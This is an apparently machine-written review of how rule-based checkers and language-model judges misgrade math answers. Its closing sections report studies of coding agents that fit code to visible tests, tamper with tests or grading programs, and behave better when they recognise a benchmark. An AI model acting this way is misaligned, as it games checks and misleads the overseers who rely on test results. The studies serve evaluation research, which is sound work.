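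For an audit, though, 38.5% is the more useful number because it estimates how often an answer rejected by the checker is correct. When a judge accepts such an answer, the audit wrongly counts it as a false accept. A perfect judge audited on these responses would therefore appear to accept 38.5% of wrong answers.

Language caused the most false rejects in this collection, for example when the key or the answer contained words. Differences in formatting and notation came next, such as an interval written in place of an inequality. The errors were spread unevenly across the sources of the problems. In one source, CN_K12, more than half of the rejected answers were correct.

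### One library, two settings

Some false rejects come from a checker's settings rather than from limits on what its software can parse. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested this by rewriting answer keys in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a period after 1/2. Rejecting such a rewrite is always an error, so the test needs no human labels.

Xin started from 4,990 answer keys, 2,000 of them synthetic, and tested four checkers. Two of the checkers were Math-Verify with different settings for finding an answer in the text.

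| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison based on DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| Cascade of exact, numeric and symbolic tests | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions, on which it crashed (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, set to look for LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, set to look for plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |

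The percentages cover only the kinds of rewrite that each checker is supposed to handle, although Xin describes the inputs as identical. The text comparison has the highest score partly because Xin left out its results on sets and unreduced fractions, where it rejected every rewrite. The two Math-Verify settings, which can be compared more directly, gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the same 31,266 rewrites, so an auditor could change a judge's measured accuracy by changing one setting.

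The acceptance rates are not estimates of recall, because models produce some of these forms more often than others. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify had an average recall of 0.93 on real answers to mathematics questions, well above either of its figures in the table. The rates also depend on the mix of keys. Without the synthetic keys, the range narrows to 57.5%–88.3%, and the top two checkers change places.

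An easy test can also make a checker look better than it is. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) reports a notation check in which the scoring program accepted 247 of 248 forms, but 201 of the 248 were the answer keys themselves and only 47 were rewrites. The program rejected one rewrite, which differed from its key only in how it wrote the fraction 25/2.

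The cascade accepted every rewrite on which it returned a verdict, but it crashed on the other 12.7%. Many grading scripts would record a crash as a rejection, and an audit would then count a judge as wrong for accepting the answer. Xin therefore recommends reporting how often a checker returns a verdict.

The cascade also accepted some wrong answers. Its numeric test allows an answer $x$ to differ from the key $k$ by one part in 10,000:

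$$|x-k| \le 10^{-4}\,|k|$$

The allowed gap grows with the key, from 0.01 for a key of 100 to 1 for a key of 10,000, so the cascade rejects 101 for the first but accepts 10,001 for the second. When Xin tested answers that were off by one, the cascade rejected all 1,081 with keys below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with keys of 10,000 or more. The overall false-accept rate of 16.0% does not reveal this threshold. A judge that correctly rejected 10,001 would appear too strict, but only on questions with large answers.

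### When the key is wrong

Better parsing and settings do not help when the answer key is wrong. It can be difficult to tell a wrong key from a parsing or settings problem without reading the model's answers. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, two researchers reviewed 100 problems that a model kept failing, and both attributed 18 of them to a genuine failure to combine the steps. The original model was no longer available, so the team retested those 18 problems on two other models, giving them the intermediate results and grading the answers by hand. Five of the problems had defective keys, and another nine had answers in a form that was hard to match. One of the two models solved all 18 at least once.

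One of the five problems asks for the smallest possible volume of a solid. The volume depends on a parameter $a$:

$$V = \frac{\pi}{30}\,(a^2+4a+8)^{5/2}$$

The expression in brackets is smallest at $a=-2$, where it equals 4, so the minimum volume is $32\pi/30 = 16\pi/15$. The answer key incorrectly lists $56\pi/15$. The model gpt-oss-20b found the correct minimum in seven of eight attempts, but a checker using this key would reject all seven even if its algebra were flawless. It would also accept an attempt that arrived at $56\pi/15$.

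Another defective key lists only one of two solutions, so it can match an incomplete answer. One that should be $x=\pm1$ contains only a backslash and the digit 1, so no sensible answer is likely to match it. The study found ten defective keys among 354 problems (2.8%). There may be more, because it found these while investigating failures and disagreements and did not search the whole set.

The precision figures also measure agreement with the answer key, which may itself be wrong. In both Huang and colleagues' study and *TinyV*, annotators received the key and judged whether an answer matched it, so a precision of 0.99 means that 99% of accepted answers match the key, not that 99% are correct. Some published error rates combine errors in the key with errors in the comparison. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of answers that a checker had marked wrong, which found that 16.4% were correct and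 had been rejected either because the key was incomplete or because the comparison failed.

A language-model checker may follow a wrong answer key, as the judges in *Judging Against the Reference* often did. Reviewing the keys separately can catch some errors. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing web-search training questions whose stored answer a model judged invalid. It also treats a question as suspect if a weak model does better on it than a strong one, since this can indicate a wrong but plausible key. Land and Bikel used a similar signal to find label errors in JudgeBench.

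However, this kind of filter can bias an audit because it also removes questions with correct keys that the reviewing model wrongly disputes. If the judge tends to make the same mistakes as that model, the remaining questions will make the judge look more accurate than it is.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer checker ignores the steps of a solution. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. If the judge's task is to grade the reasoning, it should reject this solution, and the checker's acceptance is a false accept.

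If 20% of the solutions with correct final answers contain invalid reasoning, a judge that grades reasoning perfectly would reject that 20%, and the audit would report a false-reject rate of 20%.

A substantial share of solutions with correct answers may rest on faulty reasoning. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), language models audited chains of mathematical reasoning without seeing the answer key. In 25 of the 105 chains, an auditor rejected the reasoning but the final answer matched the key. If the auditor was right every time, a perfect judge of reasoning would reject at least 24% of the solutions that the key marks correct. But the auditor's objections were not independently confirmed, and a second auditor disagreed with it on 11 of the 57 chains that both reviewed.

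Replacing the rule-based checker with a language model does not solve this problem if the model also looks only at the answer. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) instructs its model-based checker for scientific questions to compare final answers, ignore reasoning errors, and treat 16 and 16 km as equal. The last instruction avoids false rejections when the question specifies kilometres, but a checker that applied it literally could accept 16 km when the correct answer is 16 metres.

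### The case for rule-based checkers

Despite these errors, rule-based checkers have a strong advantage when only the final answer matters, because almost all of their mistakes are false rejects. Checker errors affect a judge's apparent false-reject rate only through the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is one minus the checker's precision. With a precision of 0.99 and independent errors, they add at most one percentage point to that rate. So if the answer key is right, a judge that rejects an answer the checker accepted is probably wrong, and most of the doubt is about answers the checker rejected.

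High precision does not guarantee a low false-accept rate, however. Suppose a policy gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and the checker has a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.99. It accepts 837 correct answers and about eight wrong ones, so its false-accept rate is about 8%. Precision stays high because only a tenth of the answers are wrong.

Rule-based checkers also give the same verdict each time they grade the same answer with the same software and settings, while language-model graders can be less consistent. Reflection AI, for example, removed web-search questions on which its judges had graded equivalent answers differently. Programmers can often trace a rule-based checker's mistake to a particular rule, whereas a language model's false accepts rarely have such a simple explanation. Xin could explain the off-by-one errors exactly, and a tighter tolerance would remove many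 of them.

Model-based checkers tend to recognise more correct answers but also to accept more wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The language model did worse on both measures, rejecting 16.2% of correct answers and accepting 33.6% of wrong ones. The same survey reports that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Stronger models can do much better. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* found that a grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro performed almost as well as human graders on its olympiad problems.

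When the answer is a set or list, Math-Verify can reject a correct response if the model splits it between two boxes, according to *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025). OpenAI's o3 accepts such answers, but it also gives credit for sets that are only partly correct.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether model-based checkers accept text that contains no answer. They attached 13 kinds of fake answer to 471 questions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 77.9% of the fakes of one kind. Larger models usually accepted fewer fakes, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B still accepted 37.8% of the same kind. xVerify-3B-Ia, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, was the most resistant and accepted about 1% or less of each main kind.

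A checker's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict how well it resisted being fooled. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check answers and tested it on answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. Training raised its average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But a misleading opening sentence then fooled the model 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7%. A policy rewarded by this checker eventually learned to earn rewards by writing a single bracket or meaningless text. The rewards from the rule-based checker stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout training.

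A hybrid checker uses a language model only for answers that the rules reject. In Huang and colleagues' tests, adding a small untrained model to Math-Verify raised average recall from about 0.93 to 0.96 and lowered average precision from about 0.995 to 0.98. On the hardest set, precision fell further, from 0.988 to 0.954. For training, the higher recall may be worth the lower precision. In an audit, the hybrid has another drawback, because a judge and a checker that both rely on language models are more likely to make the same mistakes.

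## One symbolic checker and two judges on the same answers

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so a judge that accepts a rejected answer may well be right. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* tested this by running a symbolic checker and a language-model judge on the same responses. One of the researchers then read a sample of the disputed responses to decide which grader was right.

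The checker follows the steps described in the previous section, and a response that fails at any of them counts as rejected.

The first judge was Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with eight billion parameters, and the second was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They received the same prompt, which included the answer key, but graded different samples. Both samples drew on NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems, and on AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers.

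| Judge | Responses | Both accept | Both reject | Only the judge accepts | Only the checker accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 400 | 217 | 124 | 59 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 997 | 167 | 702 | 127 | 1 |

An auditor who trusted the checker would report a false-accept rate of 32.2% for the small judge (59 of 183 responses the checker rejected) and 15.3% for GPT-5.5 (127 of 829). The false-reject rates would be zero for the small judge and 0.6% for GPT-5.5. Both judges would look lenient, GPT-5.5 about half as much as the small judge.

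However, the two rates are not comparable, because the checker accepted 54% of the first sample and 17% of the second. A judge's apparent false-accept rate tends to rise with the share of correct responses, even if the judge stays the same.

The researchers also infer from the zero in the first row that the checker made no false accepts, with an upper limit of 0.75%. This is weak evidence because the small judge was lenient, accepting 276 of the 400 responses. Both graders also used the same answer keys, so if a key was wrong, both could accept the same wrong answer.

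### Which grader was right

The researchers sampled 40 of GPT-5.5's 127 disputed acceptances, choosing some from each of the checker's reasons for rejection. The adjudicator saw the end of each response, the key and a grading note, but neither grader's verdict. Six responses broke off before reaching an answer, which left 34 decisions.

| Why the checker rejected the response | Disagreements | Adjudicated | Checker or key at fault | Judge at fault |
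|---|---|---|---|---|
| It could not parse the answer | 75 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| The response had no boxed answer | 35 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| It found the answer unequal to the key | 17 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 127 | 34 | 24 | 10 |

Of the 24 cases in the fourth column, 18 are correct answers that the checker could not parse or match, and six are responses with a defective answer key. Some of the parsing failures were trivial, such as those where the key had the letter of a multiple-choice option attached to it.

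To estimate the judge's errors among all 127 disagreements, the researchers weighted each row by its size:

$$75\cdot\tfrac{1}{22} + 35\cdot\tfrac{8}{9} + 17\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} \approx 40$$

That makes the judge responsible for 32% of the disagreements and the checker or its keys for the other 68%, or about 87 responses.

One person adjudicated a small sample, in which only three cases represent the 17 answers in the third row. The blinding was also limited. Every sampled response had the same pair of verdicts, so an adjudicator who knew how the sample was drawn would have known both verdicts.

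### Recalculating the judge's error rate

GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted about 40 responses, and both graders rejected another 702. If all 702 were truly wrong, the judge's false-accept rate was

$$\frac{40}{702+40} \approx 5.4\%$$

compared with the apparent 15.3%. A perfect judge would have accepted the other 87 disputed responses, so the audit would have given it a false-accept rate of 10.5%.

Some of the assumptions favor the judge. If all six undecided responses count as its errors, because an unfinished response deserves no credit, the rate rises to about 6.8%. The calculation also treats the responses with defective keys as correct, although the adjudication only attributed these cases to the key and did not establish that each response was right.

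Nobody checked the 702 joint rejections. If 5% of them, or 35 responses, were correct, the judge's false-accept rate would barely change, at 5.7%, but its false-reject rate would rise from below 1% to about 12%. The adjudication therefore gives a rough estimate of how often GPT-5.5 was too lenient, but not of how often it was too strict.

The researchers report that the checker was at fault on 8.7% of all responses. This understates how often it rejected correct responses, because most of the responses were wrong. If the graders were right whenever they agreed, about 255 responses were correct and the checker rejected 87 of them, a false-reject rate of 34%.

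That is far above the roughly 10% found in studies of ordinary mathematics sets, probably in part because of the choice of problems. The NuminaMath responses came from 50 problems in a set that the researchers had built from questions Qwen3-8B-Base failed eight times in a row. The same checker had graded those attempts, so problems with faulty answer keys or hard-to-match answers were more likely to enter the set.

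### Credit for unfinished work

About 31 of the judge's estimated 40 errors involve responses without a boxed answer. The adjudicator found eight of these errors, and in each one GPT-5.5 gave credit to a response that stopped in the middle of its reasoning.

Unfinished responses were common because the researchers limited the NuminaMath responses to 4,096 tokens (word fragments). On the same 50 problems, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached this limit without boxing an answer in 53.8% of its unaided attempts, compared with 0.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. The study's main experiments allowed four times as many tokens, so GPT-5.5 would probably have made fewer of these errors on those responses.

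*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* tested its answer grader, also a language model, on 473 constructed cases and found a related weakness. The grader made three errors, each time by accepting an empty answer.

Rejecting responses that lack a final answer, before the judge reads them, could prevent most such errors. In the GPT-5.5 sample, this would have removed about 31 wrong acceptances and lowered the judge's false-accept rate from 5.4% to about 1.2%, but it would also have rejected about four correct answers.

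### Whole-number answers hide the problem

Almost all of GPT-5.5's disagreements with the checker were on NuminaMath, where answers take many forms.

| Problems | Responses the checker rejected | Of these, accepted by GPT-5.5 | Apparent false-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | 585 | 125 | 21.4% |
| AIME | 244 | 2 | 0.8% |

The checker caused much of this gap, but not all of it. Since only two disagreements were on AIME, at least 38 of the judge's estimated 40 errors were on NuminaMath, which gives a false-accept rate of about 8% there. So the judge was more lenient on NuminaMath, perhaps because so many responses were unfinished. The AIME responses also came from different models, so the form of the answers may not be the only cause.

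*KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of mathematics exam questions, reports similarly high agreement on whole-number answers. GPT-5, the judge, agreed with a rule-based checker on 99.31% of 70,431 responses. Of the 483 disagreements, 351 were answers that only the judge accepted and 132 were answers that only the checker accepted. *KCSAT-ML* concludes that the judge has no systematic tendency to be lenient or strict, although the first kind of disagreement was more than twice as common as the second.

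The 99.31% also excludes the hardest responses to grade, which are the roughly one quarter of the 95,072 responses to these questions in which the rules could not find a final answer. Some of them may have been unfinished, and GPT-5.5 tended to accept unfinished responses wrongly.

### Defective keys that the audit can and cannot expose

The adjudication helped expose the ten defective keys from the previous section. Seven of them are garbled or incomplete. One reads "15to25", and another is missing the variable name from $a=2$. A judge can often infer the intended answer from such a key, but the checker cannot parse it, so these defects tend to show up as disagreements between the two.

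The other three keys are wrong or leave out a solution. One gives 4884 as the answer to a problem about the largest palindrome of a certain kind, but the correct answer is 49894. The checker rejects that correct answer, and so does a judge that follows the key. The response is then counted among the 702 joint rejections, so an adjudicator who reads only disagreements will never see it.

The researchers tried two broader searches for grading faults, and the results barely overlapped. In one, the review of 100 failed problems described earlier, two researchers attributed 26 failures to a bad key or a similar grading fault. In the other, GPT-5.5 reviewed similar failures by six models and attributed 22% to 29% of them, depending on the model, to grading or formatting.

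The totals are close, but on the 74 problems that both searches covered, GPT-5.5 flagged only six of the 20 the researchers had flagged, along with nine others. An auditor who removed the problems on either list would probably still leave many faulty ones.

The researchers also replaced the keys of 25 problems they had flagged and tested the model again. It now solved 19 of them, but it also solved 11 of 18 problems they had left unchanged, because it had new attempts. The replacements therefore account for only part of the improvement.

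### The case for keeping the strict checker

Despite these errors, the researchers kept the symbolic checker for their main results. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* compares how often a model solves a problem when given different kinds of help, such as a correct outline of the steps or an outline taken from another problem. A judge that credits unfinished work would raise the success rate for whichever kind of help led to long partial solutions. The researchers also valued the checker's consistency and transparency.

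This reasoning is sound for comparing kinds of help, because the checker's errors depend largely on the key and the form of the answer, which are the same whatever help the model receives. The judge's errors depend more on how a response ends, which may vary with the help. But the grader comparison pools unaided and aided attempts, so it does not show how large the judge's bias would have been.

The checker's errors distort the study's totals more. The main finding is that models often solve every intermediate step of a problem separately but fail the whole problem even with help. This happened on 33% to 48% of problems, depending on the model. Without the failures that GPT-5.5 attributed to grading or formatting, the range is 24% to 37%.

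Other researchers use hybrid checkers. In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026), a judge reviews answers that a SymPy-based checker has marked wrong. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses a judge on search questions when exact matching fails, but only if a program could extract an answer from the response.

The GPT-5.5 sample gives a rough idea of what each arrangement would achieve. The figures below assume that the two graders were right whenever they agreed, and that the checker was right about the one response that only it accepted.

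| Grading rule | Correct responses accepted | Accepted responses that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 66% | 100% |
| Judge reviews every rejection | 100% | 86% |
| Judge reviews rejections that have a boxed answer | 98% | 97% |

The third rule does well on both measures, but the assumption about joint verdicts makes all three rules look better than they are. The third rule would also be unsuitable for auditing GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5 would supply part of the standard used to grade it.

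### A judge that was usually wrong

In other disagreements, the judge is usually wrong. Omni-MATH is a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, and its developers trained a small model, Omni-Judge, to compare answers with the benchmark's answer keys. *Omni-MATH* (2024) reported that Omni-Judge and GPT-4o ranked the tested models in the same order, and took this as proof that the small judge was usable.

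In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) cleaned up the problem statements, had five stronger models answer 4,181 problems, and graded the answers with both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini. The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers.

Two mathematicians reviewed 100 of these disagreements and found a faulty key or problem statement in 14. In the remaining cases, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mainly because it could not tell whether two answers were equal. It rejected the second of these expressions because the key had the first:

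$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\sqrt{93}}{6} \qquad\qquad \frac{3+\sqrt{93}}{6}$$

A symbolic checker should match these easily. Other cases were much harder. For one problem, the key was a sum and GPT-5 had simplified it:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(n+1-i,\;2i-1) = \left\lceil \frac{n(n+1)}{3} \right\rceil$$

GPT-5 mini correctly accepted the answer. The mathematicians needed a proof to confirm that the two sides are equal, and they worked on it with a group of language models, including GPT-5.

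Omni-Judge's errors affected some models much more than others.

| Model | Accuracy according to GPT-5 mini | Accuracy according to Omni-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% |

Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro level with GPT-5, while GPT-5 mini, the other judge, scored Gemini 3 Pro more than five points higher than GPT-5. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge's score was 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini's for Gemini 3 Pro but 3.9 points higher for Kimi K2 Thinking. The title of Ballon and colleagues' paper refers to this problem, in which a benchmark can stop distinguishing strong models because its judge cannot assess their answers correctly, even when the problems are still hard enough. The mathematicians reviewed only GPT-5's answers,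 so the study does not establish how much of the gap between the two judges' scores for each model came from Omni-Judge's errors.

GPT-5 mini's advantage disappeared on the 14 disagreements where the key or problem statement was faulty. It was wrong in nine of them, and Omni-Judge was wrong in five. One of these problems asks for all pairs of positive integers $(m,n)$ such that $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The key lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including $(9,2)$, because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 described the complete set.

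GPT-5 mini was instructed to treat the key as correct, so it rejected the answer. Omni-Judge accepted it because GPT-5's solutions included the four pairs in the key. By that reasoning, it would also accept an answer with extra, wrong pairs. An audit against this key would count GPT-5 mini's wrong verdict as correct and Omni-Judge's correct verdict as an error.

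## Coding agents that fit their code to the tests

Most of the outputs discussed so far were honest attempts that a faulty test suite or answer key misgraded. A coding agent can also special-case the tests, which means writing code that produces the results they expect without solving the general task. A judge that notices this and rejects the code is right, but the audit records a false reject because the code passed the tests.

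### Honest mistakes and special-casing

Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises leap years, and the tests check only 2023 and 2024. A programmer who forgets the rule for century years might write a function that accepts every year divisible by 4. A function special-cased to the tests might accept only 2024.

| Year | Correct answer | Accepts years divisible by 4 | Accepts only 2024 | In the tests? |
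|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1900 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 2028 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Both functions pass the tests but are wrong. An extra test with 2028 would catch only the special-cased function, and one with 1900 would catch only the honest mistake.

Most of the wrong programs that pass MBPP's tests read as genuine attempts at the task, as Zhang notes. The function that recognised only the one Woodall number in its tests was an exception.

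Code can fit its tests without intent to deceive. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) recount in *EvilGenie* how GenProg, an older system that repaired programs by trial and selection, was given a sorting program to fix. It produced a program that returned an empty list, which passed because the checker tested only whether the output was in order.

Some programs fall between the two kinds. For example, a program might solve small inputs by trying every possibility and return a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues call this a heuristic solution and accept that it may be an agent's best effort. The distinction matters for judging the agent's conduct, but a judge that grades correctness should reject the program either way.

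### What agents did during training

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reviews how a Qwen model behaved on software tasks built from pull requests and groups the suspicious behaviours into seven categories.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
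| Writing the patch with the evaluator in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the grading program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix in outside sources | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| All attempts | | 60.0% |

Fitting the patch to visible tests was the most common behaviour, but those attempts passed less often than average, possibly because agents do this more on tasks they are struggling with. Only the two behaviours that involved finding an existing fix were associated with a higher pass rate.

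In about 15% of all attempts, the agent fitted its patch to the visible tests and passed. These attempts make up roughly 26% of the passes, so a judge that rejected all of them would have an apparent false-reject rate of at least 26%. Some of those rejections would be real mistakes, because the review identified suspicious behaviour but did not establish that each patch was wrong.

A patch copied from the original pull request probably does what the task asks, so a judge of correctness should accept it, but a judge that also enforces rules about how the agent worked should reject it. *The Verification Horizon* reports that, on average across three versions of SWE-bench, 40.2% of attempts passed cleanly and another 28.6% passed after behaviour that a monitor flagged. A judge that enforced the monitor's rules would reject about 42% of the passes, and an audit against the tests would count all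 of those rejections as errors.

When the Qwen team penalised flagged behaviour during training, flagged passes fell to 0.6% of attempts and clean passes rose to 60.5%. The team used the same monitor to assign the penalty and measure the result, so the model may also have switched to shortcuts that the monitor did not detect. To limit this, the team regularly reviewed new attempts and added the shortcuts it found to the monitor's list.

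### Tasks that no honest program can pass

It is often hard to tell whether a passing program is special-cased. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided the difficulty by altering tests until they contradicted the task. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, and had a language model alter the tests in two ways:

- A one-off change gives a single test a wrong expected result. If a function should return 4 for the input 2, the altered test might demand 5.
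- A conflicting change keeps the correct test and adds another that demands a different result for the same input.

For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues discarded any altered test that the reference patch or the unchanged code could pass. They also dropped tasks whose original reference patch failed in their setup. This left 349 SWE-bench tasks, alongside 103 from LiveCodeBench. They instructed the agents to follow the task description, leave the tests alone, and stop if a test contradicted the description, so any agent that passed had departed from the instructions.

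In these October 2025 results, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which are shorter and self-contained.

Some of these passes involved special-casing. In others, agents edited the tests, changed how the program compares values, or made it return different results when called again. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests. OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks and mostly special-cased on the one-off tasks.

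An agent that edits a wrong test may still have written a correct program. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed an altered assertion back to match how Python classes behave. This broke an explicit instruction, but Gabor and colleagues say that correcting a faulty test is arguably desirable. The pass rate on impossible tasks therefore does not measure the share of wrong programs. An auditor can undo edits by restoring the original tests before grading, but special-cased code would still pass.

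The rates also depend heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, which already used the strict wording, letting GPT-5 flag the task for a person and end the attempt lowered its rate from 54% to 9%. This option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, points out that *ImpossibleBench* measures what a model does when no honest solution exists, not how often it takes a shortcut when an honest solution is available. Shortcuts can be far less common on ordinary tasks. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 special-cased the tests on 0.7% of 145 contest problems where the tests were sound, but on four of nine problems where the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules.

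Nine problems are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the contrast suggests that one fault can cause both kinds of checker error. A test that requires an arbitrary answer rejects correct programs and gives agents a reason to special-case it. A perfect judge would accept the correct programs that failed and reject the special-cased ones that passed, and the audit would count both verdicts as errors. Overly strict tests also occur outside experiments, for example in SWE-bench Pro.

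### Rates for newer models

Developers report related measurements in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives reward-hacking rates on impossible coding problems with and without an instruction against exploiting the tests. Gabor and colleagues cite such rates from an earlier card, which used both tests hidden from the model and an automated classifier to detect hacking.

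Outside groups have also tested newer models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports early results from a benchmark Goodhart Labs is building, in which each task contains a tempting shortcut.

| Date | Model | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Failed held-out tests; flagged by classifier | 5%; 14% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Failed held-out tests; flagged by classifier | 1%; 1% |
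| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Exploited impossible problems without the instruction; with it | 45.0%; 37.5% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Exploited impossible problems without the instruction; with it | 37.5%; 20.0% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Took a shortcut | About 30% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Took a shortcut | About 10% |

The three pairs of rows use different tasks and definitions, so only the rows within a pair are comparable. Even for one model on one set of tasks, the rate can depend on the detector. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was almost three times as high when measured by the classifier as when measured by held-out tests. Gabor and colleagues found a similar spread in their own data, where GPT-5 flagged 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's submissions as special-casing or tampering, and 25.3% when heuristic solutions were included.

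The newest models appear to exploit tests less. A report in December found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks (covered in Cawley, 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*).

Some of this improvement may apply only when a model recognises a test. In one of the Goodhart Labs tasks, peralice added a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's shortcut rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping one of the model's choices in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5.

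Fable 5.2 still did some special-casing. On a public benchmark task with known flaws, where peralice had raised the target score, the model tailored much of its optimisation to the inputs used for grading.

### Visible tests and held-out tests

One remedy is to grade programs with tests that the agent never sees. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) uses such tests to measure how much visible tests overstate how well an agent's program works. Its 30 tasks range from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the held-out tests check the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test requires both in one query. The task description states that users will combine features, and a reference program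 passes both sets of tests.

The measure is the difference between two pass rates:

$$\Delta = \text{share of visible tests passed} - \text{share of held-out tests passed}$$

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but with Claude Code the gap was still 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the surrounding software chose which drafts to improve. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. For every tenfold increase in size, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points, although size explained only a fifth of the variation.

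The clearest case of special-casing came from a task to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible test programs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier draft was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search software selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

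Zhao and colleagues call $\Delta$ a "reward hacking gap", but they found that deliberate exploits were rare when they inspected the programs. More often, features worked separately but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because its parts did not share information, which the researchers did not consider deliberate. The gap therefore measures how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality, rather than how often agents special-case the tests.

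A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 built under human supervision passed 97.8% of the visible tests in *SpecBench* but 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. Its developers had tested it against a large public suite, but that suite never checked whether it rejected invalid programs.

### Are held-out tests enough?

These results support auditing judges against held-out tests. An auditor needs to know only that a program is wrong, not whether the agent special-cased it, and the held-out tests exposed both the stored table and the disconnected database. Held-out tests also usually cost less than a judge, and text planted in a program to persuade a judge cannot change the test results.

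*EvilGenie* tested three ways of detecting exploits by coding agents: held-out tests, a check for edits to the test files, and a language-model judge. Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, with most of the tests in a folder that the agents could read and edit. They withheld a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. People reviewed the flagged cases.

The next table covers Claude Code's submissions that passed all the visible tests on the 145 problems with sound tests. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

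| Kind of submission | Passed held-out tests too | Failed a held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 61 | 2 |
| Special-cased | 0 | 1 |
| Heuristic solution | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the 61 honest submissions in the first column are correct and the other nine programs are wrong, including two that were too slow. A perfect judge would reject nine of the 70 programs that the visible tests accept, so its apparent false-reject rate would be 13%. It would reject three of the 64 programs that pass both the visible and held-out tests, or 5%, so adding the held-out tests removes most of the distortion but not all of it.

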